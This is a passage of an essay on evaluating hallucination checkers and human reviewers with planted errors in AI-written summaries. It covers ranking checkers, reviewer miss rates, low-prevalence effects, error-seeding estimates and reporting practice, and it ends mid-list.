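The researchers also tested whether their checker had only learned to recognize the style of the model that planted the errors. They had trained it on errors written by Qwen3-32B, so they made new test sets with Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 3.3. F1 for whole reviews fell by one or two points with Mistral and rose by up to two with Llama. This is good evidence that the checker doesn't depend on one model's style. But all three models followed the same instructions and list of error types, so the test can't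 show whether the checker depends on those.

### Does the ranking hold?

In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of rankings. They studied language models that turn word problems, such as how to schedule deliveries, into equations and code. A typical error is writing "at most two" where the problem requires exactly two. They tested two checkers on 484 correct solutions, 1,266 solutions with a single planted error, and 6,292 solutions that thirteen models had produced normally and experts had labelled.

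Both checkers use the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. One reads everything in a single pass, and the other, OptArgus, divides the work among specialised agents.

| Test | Single pass | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions passed without any complaint | 48% | 85% |
| Planted errors whose exact type the checker named first | 34% | 40% |
| F1 for detecting natural errors | 0.52 | 0.62 |

OptArgus did better on all three, and the ranking stayed the same when Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different language model. With only two checkers, though, the ranking had a 50% chance of matching by luck. Scores on the planted and natural tests can't be compared, because the planted test measures whether a checker names the right error and the natural test measures whether it notices one.

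The thirteen models include leading general-purpose models and models fine-tuned for this task, so the natural errors don't all come from one kind of system. But most of the errors in such a set come from the models that err more often. Evaluators plant errors because natural ones are scarce, and that scarcity also limits the natural sets they could use to check the planted ones.

Other comparisons are less encouraging. In *HalluPeer*, the trained Qwen2.5-7B had an accuracy of 88% on planted errors, compared with 63% for the untrained Qwen3-32B. On real reviews, the average of their scores on faulty and faultless reviews was 78% for the trained model and 83% for the untrained one. That difference is only a couple of errors and could be chance, but the trained model's 25-point lead had disappeared. The planted test favoured the trained model because it had been trained on errors planted the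 same way.

Goyal and Durrett's results show a different problem, which is that checkers can score too similarly on planted errors to be ranked. Their three designs scored 96.4%, 95.4% and 94.8% on one set of planted errors, and the design that scored highest there scored lowest on the matching real summaries. They also tested successive versions of a checker during training. Its accuracy on planted errors rose steadily while its accuracy on real ones fluctuated, so the planted-error score didn't help identify the best version.

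A ranking therefore seems most trustworthy when no checker has trained on the kind of error being tested and the errors are hard enough to separate the checkers' scores. OptArgus fits this pattern, but one comparison of two checkers is weak evidence for a general rule.

### The case for planting errors anyway

Jing and colleagues defend synthetic tests on mostly practical grounds. They agree that natural errors are more valuable, but argue that a team that builds its system carefully will have few of them, especially early on, and should still test, just as software developers invent awkward test cases. They also expect their conclusions to generalise, because their sources were real customer chats and hotel reviews, repetition and noise included, and some of their planted errors were subtle enough to pass for natural ones and to fool GPT-4.

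As in software testing, a checker's failure on a planted case is more informative than a pass. GPT-4 gave full marks to a summary that said a card charge "will not be dropped automatically", when the customer had been told that it would be. This shows that GPT-4 can overlook a "not", however rare such errors are in practice. Good results on planted cases did not carry over for Goyal and Durrett's checkers, which passed more than nine in ten of them but did little better than guessing on BBC summaries.

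The subtlety of planted errors is a weaker argument that results carry over, because an error can be hard to detect without being realistic. Kryściński and colleagues found that models of their day made mistakes with negation less often than with names or numbers. Some of Jing and colleagues' other errors are unlike anything a summariser would write, such as a comparison between a satisfied customer and Jane Goodall after her research on chimpanzees. They did tailor their prompts to likely mistakes, for example by asking for changes to numbers because a model might confuse three bedrooms with two bathrooms. That makes planted errors more realistic, but without natural errors they could not test whether it was enough.

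Later results support part of the defence. *HalluPeer* shows that practice on planted errors can help a checker with real ones, and Li and colleagues' two checkers ranked in the same order on both kinds of error. Neither result supports using a checker's score on planted errors to estimate how many real errors it will miss.

*SHAM-Bench* also offers some support for planting inferences and overreach in particular. GPT-5-mini missed 2,524 of the 10,066 passages that people had marked as unsupported. GPT-5.4 classified the missed passages and attributed 64% of them to human labelling errors. Of the rest, nearly 70% were overgeneralisations or unsupported details. Nobody checked GPT-5.4's classifications by hand, so these percentages are rough.

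### Three kinds of mismatch

Planted errors can differ from unprompted ones in how common each type of error is, the form errors take within a type, and the text around them. Some of these differences are easier to correct for than others.

Wrong proportions of error types are the easiest problem to fix. Suppose a checker catches 90% of planted overreach and 60% of planted unsupported inferences. On a test with equal numbers of both, its overall recall is 75%. If ordinary summaries contain four unsupported inferences for every case of overreach, its expected recall on them is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60%, or 66%. To make this correction, the evaluator needs a separate score for each type and a rough count of how often each occurs in real summaries, but doesn't have to plant new claims.

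This correction can be small even when some categories of error are much more common than others. In the natural set that Li and colleagues built, errors in the variables were 12 times as common as errors in the objective (the quantity the solution should maximise or minimise). Yet OptArgus's score for identifying the broad category of error was 0.51 when all four categories were weighted equally and 0.49 when they were weighted by frequency.

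Reweighting doesn't help if planted and real errors of the same type take different forms. Goyal and Durrett's rule-made set included some errors about who did what, and these were also common in model-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. But nearly all the planted ones were swapped pronouns, while the models' errors came from joining sentences badly. A checker could catch every swapped pronoun and still accept a summary that puts the boys' hospital stay "at the U.S. Virgin Islands".

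The same could happen with overreach. A generator told to exaggerate may write "proved" where an ordinary summary would just drop a hedge. *HalluPeer* acknowledges a related limit of its method, which is that edits to single sentences may not reproduce errors that come from faulty reasoning across a whole paper.

An evaluator can test for this kind of mismatch by collecting natural examples of one type and comparing the checker's recall on those and on planted ones. Fifty natural examples give a margin of error of 11 to 14 percentage points, which is too wide for a precise estimate but narrow enough to reveal a fall from 90% to 50%.

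The surrounding text mainly affects false alarms. In a deliberately imperfect summary, the supported claims are usually plain statements that a generator wrote to be supported. Ordinary summaries contain many claims that are harder to verify. In Luo and colleagues' investment memos, for example, the checking program could only partly verify a large share of the claims. A checker that rarely flags the plain statements may flag many of the harder ones, much as the trained Qwen3-32B raised more false alarms on material outside the selected reviews. The evaluator can test for this by running the checker on ordinary summaries with nothing planted in them and having someone compare each flagged claim with the source.

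## What do planted errors show about human reviewers?

Qualified people can miss most of the serious errors planted in AI-written text, even when they have plenty of time and are looking for problems. In other experiments, people reject most of the faulty text. The result depends heavily on how hard the errors are to see, and probably also on how many errors people expect.

An evaluator who plants errors in a summary can count how many a reviewer misses. With an ordinary summary, the evaluator can only compare the reviewer's findings with another reader's, and both may have missed the same error, as happened in *STORYSUMM*.

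Known errors also make reviews easier to judge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), paid contractors compared pairs of reviews of computer code. They often disagreed about which was better, but they agreed more when they had a description of a known bug to look for.

### Misleading summaries

In an early test of this kind, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022) asked paid labellers to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Each labeller wrote an honest summary and a misleading one with a flaw they tried to make hard to detect. Other labellers, who hadn't seen the text before, then listed every flaw they could find, with no time limit. Some also saw eight criticisms written by a language model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

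Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without the model's criticisms and 45% of the time with them. Each figure has a standard error of five percentage points, so the true improvement could plausibly be from 4 to 32 points.

On ordinary model-written summaries, labellers found something to criticise 54% of the time without help and 78% with it. The increase could mean that they were more thorough, or just that they were accepting bad criticisms. With help, they also found more of the planted flaws, so at least some of the improvement was real. The people who had written the misleading summaries also judged about the same share of criticisms valid when labellers had help (71%) as when they didn't (73%).

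The model is old, and a current one would probably help more. The 27% doesn't depend on the model, but it may partly reflect the instructions, which told labellers to read only as much of the text as they needed.

### Inserted bugs and natural bugs

McAleese and colleagues ran a similar test with code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each answer. Language models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. The researchers think this was mainly because the reviewers made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know particular code libraries well enough.

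The researchers also collected natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced in ordinary use. The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average than the natural ones. Planted errors are therefore not always easier to catch.

However, the researchers selected the inserted and natural bugs in opposite ways. They asked contractors to check that a model reviewer missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the inserted bugs subtler. The natural set contained only bugs that a person had already noticed. A fair comparison would also need natural bugs that nobody had noticed, which are hard to collect.

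ChatGPT's training data, most of which wasn't code, contained natural errors that people had missed. The researchers ran their model reviewer on answers that one contractor had rated flawless, then asked people to recheck the answers it flagged. They agreed that 24% of these had a substantial problem. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without the model's help, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. The gap exaggerates the benefit of the model's help, because the first group included only answers the model had flagged.

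The model reviewers also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Contractors who edited a model's review reported fewer than the models but more than people working alone. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs solved a difficult competition problem, and the model's comments made no significant difference.

An explanation from the model that gave the answer may be even less useful. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged a model's answers to maths problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. That difference is about four judgments out of 152 and could easily be chance, but there is no sign that seeing the reasoning helped.

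### Doctors and AI drafts

Professionals can also miss errors that matter a great deal. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

- a typo in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice about Covid-19 vaccines
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
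- a reply that blamed a stomach bug for a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

Each of the four errors got past at least 65% of the 20 doctors, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. Only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft without edits. So at least 20% edited each faulty draft but left the error in, which means that edits don't prove someone checked the draft properly.

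In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance. The researchers suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. That is plausible, but a doctor writing from scratch might also have overlooked the ketoacidosis, so the miss rates alone don't show how much the drafts contributed. The sample is also small, so a miss rate of 65% among 20 doctors is compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 85%.

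Unlike the errors in a deliberately imperfect summary, most of these take medical knowledge as well as careful reading to find. At least one is an omission. Omissions in AI-drafted clinical notes may be particularly hard to spot, according to *For the record* (2026), because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. The same review of research has a more encouraging result for other errors, in notes produced by speech recognition, where human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

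Other experiments have tested doctors with wrong advice from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

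Training doesn't reliably prevent this. Sánchez also describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some of them received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have helped. The problem may not be specific to AI either. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when it was attributed to a human expert.

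### Making reviewers think before they accept

In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of getting people to think before they accept an AI's suggestion. They asked 34 employees of a multinational company to answer eight questions on topics such as maternity leave and hotel bookings. For each question, participants had a reference document, averaging about 550 words, and an answer suggested by an AI. Four of these answers were accurate, and four were plausible but not faithful to the document. The researchers chose the faulty answers from a model's ordinary output, so the errors were natural, but the researchers controlled how many there were.

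Each participant had one of three devices, which was active for half of the questions. One device made participants write their own answer before they saw the AI's. Another made them read the document first. The third highlighted the sentences in the document most similar to the AI's answer.

Participants used at least part of the AI's answer 92% of the time when it was accurate, but only 13% of the time when it wasn't. None of the devices significantly reduced how often participants used faulty answers or how much those answers harmed the quality of their own. But 13% left little room for improvement, and a study of 34 people could easily miss a modest benefit. The highlighting may also have worked badly, since one participant complained that it nearly always marked the wrong part of the document.

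The AI sometimes influenced people even after they had written their own answer. One participant first wrote that they didn't have the information, but after seeing the AI's answer, they replaced this with the AI's unsupported claim about reduced benefits.

Some responses were also hard to classify as catching or missing the error. When the AI wrongly wrote that employees could use the company credit card for a personal hotel booking, one participant kept that sentence and added the correct rule about using a personal card. An evaluator who asks people to edit flawed summaries will probably see similar contradictions, and should decide beforehand how to score them.

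### When reviewers expect errors

People who expect errors look harder, so a test that warns reviewers about errors probably overestimates how many they would catch in their normal work, and may also overestimate how often they would object to sound claims. Ashktorab and colleagues told participants that the AI might be wrong and that they should check its answers against the document. That warning may partly explain why participants missed few errors, but expecting errors can't explain all the results in the table.

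| Study | Reviewers' task | Items with planted errors | Result for planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, without help | List every flaw | One summary in three | 73% missed |
| Medical Economics | Review and edit drafts | 4 of 18 | At least 65% missed each one |
| Ashktorab and colleagues | Write a faithful answer | 4 of 8 | Faulty answers used 13% of the time |

Saunders and colleagues' labellers were looking for flaws and still missed 73% of the planted ones. These flaws were designed to be subtle, and the texts were several times longer than Ashktorab and colleagues' documents. No study seems to have compared reviewers who know that some errors are planted with reviewers of the same summaries who don't, so how much difference this knowledge makes is unknown.

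Blinding reduces this bias. At a minimum, reviewers shouldn't know which summaries contain planted errors or how many there are. Ideally, they also wouldn't know when they are being tested. An employer could get reviewers' consent in advance to occasional planted errors over several months, then include them in ordinary work. Someone would have to remove any planted errors that reviewers missed before anyone relied on the summaries.

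The evaluator also has to decide whether to tell reviewers that an AI wrote the summary. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) found that 69 readers with a background in machine learning couldn't reliably tell AI-written research abstracts from human ones, but their beliefs about who wrote an abstract still affected how they rated it. A test should therefore give reviewers the same information about authorship that they would have at work, and keep it constant when comparing summaries.

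### When errors are rare

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

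Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They distinguished between people's ability to tell targets from everything else and the amount of evidence they need before reporting one. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence, but their ability didn't change reliably. Small studies tended to find larger effects, so the average may be somewhat exaggerated.

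Suppose a reviewer of AI summaries flags 80% of faulty claims and 20% of supported ones when half of the claims are faulty. In the standard model of such decisions, the reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each claim is and flags it if that impression exceeds a threshold. If the reviewer raises the threshold by half a standard deviation, they flag only 63% of faulty claims and 9% of supported ones. They can still tell faulty claims from supported ones as well as before, but an evaluator who counted only misses would conclude that they had got worse.

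Reviewers may also miss errors because their attention wanders. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Experience doesn't seem to help much, as Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals.

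If this carries over to reading, a test in which half of the claims are faulty will overestimate how many faults reviewers catch in ordinary summaries. In Luo and colleagues' investment memos, for example, the documents contradicted fewer than 2% of the claims. Sánchez makes a similar criticism of the radiologists' experiment, because AI systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. But the experiment's results could still be too pessimistic, since the radiologists may have taken less care because their decisions had no consequences for patients.

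Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted ambiguous items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include items they had previously left out. Overreach is a fuzzy category, so a reviewer who rarely sees a blatant exaggeration might start to flag mild ones, or even fair paraphrases. By contrast, feedback after every decision made people in the search experiments more reluctant to report rare targets. Reviewers in a test should therefore get only the feedback they would get at work.

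Realistic error rates make a test much longer. If 2% of claims are faulty, a reviewer has to judge 1,000 claims to meet 20 faulty ones, which would take almost 17 hours at a minute per claim. Ten reviewers could judge 100 claims each, but with only two faulty claims per person, the test would measure the group's performance but not any individual's. A quicker option is to give some reviewers a batch with many errors and others a batch with few, and measure how much recall and false alarms change.

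## What do the numbers from such a test mean?

The numbers measure how one checker did on one collection of planted claims. Some, such as recall for each category, may hold for other claims of similar difficulty. Others, such as the share of flags that are correct, depend on how many faults the evaluator planted and can be very different on ordinary summaries.

### A score belongs to a checker and a test

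Belikova and Rykov write the score of a checker *d* on a test *B* as an average:

*S*(*d*; *B*) = average of *μ*(*ℓ̂*, *ℓ*) over the cases in *D*

*D* is the test's collection of cases, each with a source, a text to check and a correct label, *ℓ*. The checker's label is *ℓ̂*, and *μ* is the scoring rule, which might give 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The score is an average over the cases in one particular test, so "this checker scores 80%" is incomplete without the name of the test.

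The score can therefore change while the checker stays the same. Blatant exaggerations in *D* will raise the score, and a different scoring rule could raise or lower it. Evaluators also have to convert the checker's output into the test's format. If the checker gives probabilities, they have to choose a cut-off. If it highlights only the word "proved" and the answer key marks the whole sentence, they have to decide whether that counts as a catch. Belikova and Rykov give an example in which the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the key marks characters, words, names or sentences.

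In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detection methods on 17 datasets under one set of rules, using answers from several language models. How well a method worked depended on both the task and the model that wrote the answers.

### The same checker with fewer faults

Suppose a checker flags 5% of supported claims, 40% of unsupported inferences and 85% of overreach. The table shows the results in a test with many faults and in production, where people use the summaries.

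| | Share flagged | Claims in the test | Flags in the test | Claims in production | Flags in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 5% | 400 | 20 | 900 | 45 |
| Unsupported inferences | 40% | 300 | 120 | 80 | 32 |
| Overreach | 85% | 300 | 255 | 20 | 17 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 395 | 1,000 | 94 |

In the test, 255 of the 395 flags (65%) are on overreach. In production, only 17 of 94 are (18%), and almost half the flags are on supported claims. The checker flags exactly the same share of each category in both settings, but an editor who had seen only the test results might conclude that it had broken.

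The production mixture is invented, and real mixtures vary a lot, judging from Luo and colleagues' investment memos. An evaluator who has roughly counted each category in their own summaries can quickly redo the table.

The calculation assumes that claims within a category are equally hard to check in the test and in production. If production overreach is subtler and the checker catches only half of it, the editor gets 87 flags, of which 10 are on overreach. If production's supported claims are harder to verify and the false alarm rate doubles to 10%, the editor gets 139 flags, of which 17 are on overreach. The share of flags on overreach falls to about 12% in both cases, but subtler overreach means seven more exaggerations reach readers, while harder supported claims give the editor 45 more flags to look into. The evidence on whether rates carry over from test to production is mixed, so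 it makes sense to try several values.

### Working back from flags to errors

The share of claims a checker flags in ordinary summaries is a poor estimate of the share that are faulty, though people often want to use it that way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This judge will approve 87% of the answers from a model that is right 95% of the time, and 60% of the answers from a model that is right half the time. Its approval rate matches the model's true accuracy only when that accuracy is 75%.

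Lee and colleagues recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For a fact-checker, it becomes:

share of faulty claims = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

In the production example, the flag rate is 9.4% and the false alarm rate is 5%. In the test, the checker caught 375 of 600 faulty claims, a recall of 62.5%. With that recall, the formula estimates that 7.7% of claims are faulty, but the true share is 10%. The estimate is too low because the checker is worse at catching inferences than overreach, and the test had equal numbers of each, whereas production has four inferences for every case of overreach. The checker's recall on production faults is 49%. With that figure, the formula gives exactly 10%.

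The uncorrected 9.4% was closer to the truth than the corrected 7.7%. That was luck, since 45 false alarms nearly cancelled out 51 missed faults. But it shows that correcting an estimate with the wrong recall can make it less accurate.

Lee and colleagues show that the method still works when errors become more or less common, as long as the judge's verdicts depend only on whether an answer is correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when the verdicts also depend on which model wrote the answer. The formula divides by Youden's J, which is recall minus the false alarm rate and equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by one model and 0.09 for answers by another. Dividing by 0.09 makes any error in the numerator about 11 times as large. In this case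 study, a comparison that used the same judge error rates for both models ranked the wrong one higher, with high apparent confidence.

Planted claims have the same weakness if the evaluator measures a checker's rates on one generator's claims and uses them to correct the checker's results on another's. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before relying on shared rates. This requires labelled examples from each model, so sharing rates saves less labelling.

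The correction also fails when a checker flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge for AI agents that handle transactions had a recall of about 20% and reported no errors in one batch. According to the paper, nobody can put an upper limit on the true error rate from that result without independent human labels. This is slightly too strong, because if a checker with 20% recall on such errors flags none of 1,000 claims, the true rate is probably below about 1.5%. But someone has to measure that recall on the same kind of material, which in practice still requires independent human labels.

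Any corrected figure needs a margin of error that covers the uncertainty in both the new summaries and the measured rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a good example. GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviewers of the same paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers resampled whole papers 10,000 times and redrew both of GPT-5.4's rates each time. They said they assumed these rates held for all 65,704 pairs.

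### Error seeding

Software testers addressed a similar problem in the 1970s with error seeding. Someone adds known faults to a program, testers look for faults of any kind, and the share of known faults they find is used to estimate how many unknown ones they missed. A 1977 report for the US Air Force, *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, credits the suggestion to internal memoranda by Harlan Mills. The usual citation is Mills's 1972 report for IBM, *On the Statistical Validation of Computer Programs*. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by tagging some, releasing them, and checking what share of the next catch has tags.

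A guide from the US National Bureau of Standards gives Mills's formula as *E* = *IS*/*K*, where *S* is the number of planted errors, *K* is the number of planted errors that testers find, *I* is the number of original errors they find, and *E* is the estimated total number of original errors.

Suppose evaluators plant 50 errors in a set of AI summaries. Reviewers catch 40 of them, along with 12 errors that the generator made unprompted. The estimated total of unprompted errors is 12 × 50 / 40, or 15, which implies that the reviewers missed three.

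The formula assumes that planted and unprompted errors are equally easy to catch. If reviewers catch only half of the unprompted errors, there are 24 of them and the reviewers missed 12, four times as many as estimated. The reviewers' results would be the same in both cases, with 40 planted errors and 12 others caught.

Chance adds more uncertainty. One common way to calculate a margin of error, which Lee and colleagues adapt for AI judges, adds two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the results. For 40 out of 50, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%, which puts the estimate between 13.5 and 18 unprompted errors. The count of 12 could also have been different by chance. If there were 15 errors, reviewers who catch 80% of errors would usually find between 9 and all 15, which would put the estimate anywhere from 11 to 19.

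A perfect result proves little when only a few errors were planted. If testers find all *S* planted errors and no others, the National Bureau of Standards guide gives *S*/(*S* + 1) as the confidence that the program has no other errors. That is 99% for 99 planted errors but only 80% for four, the number in the example summary of the migraine trial.

#### When errors aren't equally hard

Some errors are also harder to find than others. According to the Air Force report, this usually makes the estimate too low, because if some errors are very hard to find, testers are really sampling only the easier ones, and the estimate covers only those. *Hazards of optimal proofreading* calculates how large the effect could be for misprints. Assuming that every misprint is equally easy to find made the estimate of remaining errors too low by a factor of at least 2.5 in one group of cases, and by a factor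 of 22 for values that seemed quite plausible in practice.

Knight and Ammann (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*, tested the assumptions by planting errors in 17 Pascal programs that different people had written for the same task. This produced 408 versions with one planted error each. A later summary, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, reports that planted and original errors were about equally hard to find overall, which supports Mills's method. But errors of the same type varied in how hard they were to find, and a planted error sometimes corrected an original one. Similarly, if an evaluator asks a summary generator to write "the drug prevents migraine", nobody can tell whether it would have exaggerated that finding anyway.

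Offutt and Hayes (1995), in *A Semantic Model of Program Faults*, point out that a small edit can produce an obvious error. Writing a minus sign instead of a plus sign changes one character but can make every result wrong. Planted faults hide the differences between testing methods if they are too easy, because every method looks good, or too hard, because every method looks bad. Offutt and Hayes suggest calling a set of planted faults realistic if its spread of difficulty matches that of real faults, and measuring difficulty by counting how many test cases expose each fault.

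An evaluator could adapt this by running ten varied checkers on both planted and unprompted errors and counting how many catch each error. If nearly all ten catch most of the planted errors but only three or four catch a typical unprompted one, Mills's formula will give an estimate that is much too low. However, the comparison leaves out unprompted errors that no one has found yet.

#### An estimate without planted errors

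Two reviewers who work independently can estimate how many errors they missed, even if no errors were planted. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) analyses a formula for this that the mathematician George Pólya described in 1975. If one proofreader finds *a* errors, another finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, the total is about *ab*/*c*. If two reviewers find 12 and 10 errors, with eight in common, the estimated total is 15. Together they have found 14, so they would estimate that they missed one.

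This avoids the question of whether planted errors are realistic, but some errors are still harder to find than others. Reviewers tend to find the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones, which makes *c* too large and the estimate too low. Two checkers built on the same language model would probably overlap even more. The estimate is also unstable when the numbers are small. In an example from the Air Force report, two testers find 20 and 25 bugs in a program. The estimated total is 125 if both found four of the same bugs, 100 if five, and 83 if six.

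### What the test can measure

A deliberately imperfect summary is best suited to measuring recall and false alarms for each category of claim. The evaluator needs accurate labels and enough claims to measure these, but doesn't need to know how common errors are in production. If a fact-checker catches 85% of the planted overreach, its recall on that test is 85% however common overreach is elsewhere. The margin of error depends on the number of claims in the category, not in the whole test, so a test with 1,000 claims but only 20 cases of overreach would give an imprecise estimate of recall on overreach.

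The test also shows whether a checker accepts nearly all inferences, rejects nearly all of them, or divides them in some consistent way. If it flags 40%, for example, the evaluator can compare the flagged inferences with the unflagged ones. The checker may be rejecting far-fetched inferences and accepting safe ones, which could be useful, or it may be flagging only those that lack the word "may".

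Comparing two checkers claim by claim is more precise than comparing their total scores. Suppose checker A catches 80 of 100 overreaching claims and checker B catches 72. If A caught 10 that B missed and B caught 2 that A missed, the difference is probably real, because two equally good checkers would split 12 disagreements at least that unevenly only about 4% of the time. But if A caught 20 that B missed and B caught 12 that A missed, the scores would be the same, and two equally good checkers would split the 32 disagreements at least that unevenly about 20% of the time.

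Repeated verdicts on one claim don't count as separate evidence. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested whether models notice errors planted in manuscripts, such as changing "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods". The analysis groups verdicts by the 145 planted errors. Without this grouping, a few errors that every model finds easy could make the results look more certain than they are.

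Finally, the test can reveal regressions, where a new version of a checker gets worse at something the old version did well. To find them, the evaluator reruns the test on the same claims whenever the model or its instructions change. The total score can hide a regression, since a new version could catch ten more inferences but ten fewer exaggerations and score the same. Running each version several times helps separate real changes from random ones. If developers adjust a checker's instructions until it does well on these claims, its score will overstate how well it does on new ones, so the evaluator should also set aside some claims that the developers never see.

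### What the test can't measure

| What someone might want to know | Why the test doesn't show it | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| How often production summaries contain errors | The evaluator chose how many faults to plant | People labelling a random sample of production summaries |
| How the generator normally behaves | It wrote the faults because the evaluator asked for them | The same generator writing summaries it means to be accurate |
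| How much harm an error does | Every planted claim in a category counts the same | Specialists rating the likely consequences of each error |
| Whether a checker notices missing caveats | The summary has no false sentence to flag | Summaries with caveats removed, and a question about what is missing |
| How a checker handles errors that nobody thought to plant | Recall covers only the categories in the answer key | People reading ordinary summaries to look for new kinds of error |

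The error rate among the supported claims may not match the generator's ordinary error rate, even though it was meant to get those claims right. If 5% of them turn out to be wrong, its ordinary rate is not necessarily about 5%. Handling three categories, writing hedges to order and keeping a record of its own faults is harder than writing a plain summary, so the model could make more mistakes than usual. It could also make fewer if the instructions lead it to choose simple facts.

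Recall doesn't measure how harmful the missed faults are. A checker that catches 95 of 100 planted faults may have missed five trivial ones, or the only five that give the wrong dose of a medicine. Weighting each claim by its likely harm would help, but harm depends on the reader. "The drug prevents migraine" is more dangerous in a leaflet for patients than in a briefing for neurologists who know the trial.

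Recall for missing caveats needs a different denominator, because omitted caveats can't be counted by reading the summary. Someone first has to list the caveats a good summary would include. For the migraine trial, most people would agree on the 12-week limit and the call for longer trials, but they might disagree about whether a short summary needs to mention that there were only 120 participants.

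The types of error that nobody planted are the hardest to address, because an evaluator can't adjust for a category that has no score. For example, a test that plants only unsupported inferences and overreach wouldn't show whether a checker can catch false claims that a figure is undisclosed, like those in Luo and colleagues' memos.

### Whether to flag an inference

This test counts a checker as correct whenever it flags an unsupported inference. In practice, whether a checker should flag inferences depends on what the summaries are for. A hospital that copies AI summaries into patients' records may want every addition flagged, even reasonable ones. The editors of a newsletter for investors may want summaries that draw conclusions, and would find those flags a nuisance.

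Published label schemes differ in how they treat an inference the source doesn't establish. FActScore, as Belikova and Rykov describe it, labels every claim as supported or unsupported, so such an inference has to count as unsupported. FaithBench's annotators could label it benign.

The choice can greatly change a checker's scores. These are the results for the 1,000 test claims in the earlier example, with exactly the same verdicts scored under each policy:

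| | Inferences should be flagged | Inferences are acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 62.5% | 85% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 20% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 95% | 65% |

The checker appears cautious and misses many faults under the strict policy, but catches most of them and raises too many false alarms under the permissive one. A reader who sees only one column could easily draw the wrong conclusion about how to improve the checker.

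An organisation can reasonably base the decision on whether the flags are worth an editor's time. In the production example, the checker flags 32 inferences in every 1,000 claims. If an editor takes three minutes on each, reviewing them takes about an hour and a half. That time is well spent if some of the inferences could lead to a bad decision, but probably wasted if readers would have made the same inferences themselves. An organisation can also avoid choosing between accepting and rejecting inferences by having the checker mark them separately, so that editors can label them for readers.

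If the instructions say only "flag unsupported claims", a checker that flags 40% of inferences may simply be unsure which policy the evaluator wants.

### What to report

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) listed properties that a good benchmark should have and found that no existing benchmark had them all. They also found that wrong labels hurt detectors' performance. Evaluators therefore need to disclose enough for readers to judge the weaknesses of each test.

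The wording of the checker's instructions can greatly affect the results, but it is easy to leave out of a report. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tested the effect of including the expected number of errors in a proofreading prompt. This raised GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number of errors from 0.58 to 0.99. Its score for how well its findings overlapped with the actual errors was 0.20 both times, so the higher count score didn't reflect better error detection. The paper recommends leaving the expected number out of the prompt unless the evaluator is testing its effect.

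A report on a test with deliberately imperfect summaries should include:

- the kinds of source, how long they were, and whether the checker saw all of each one
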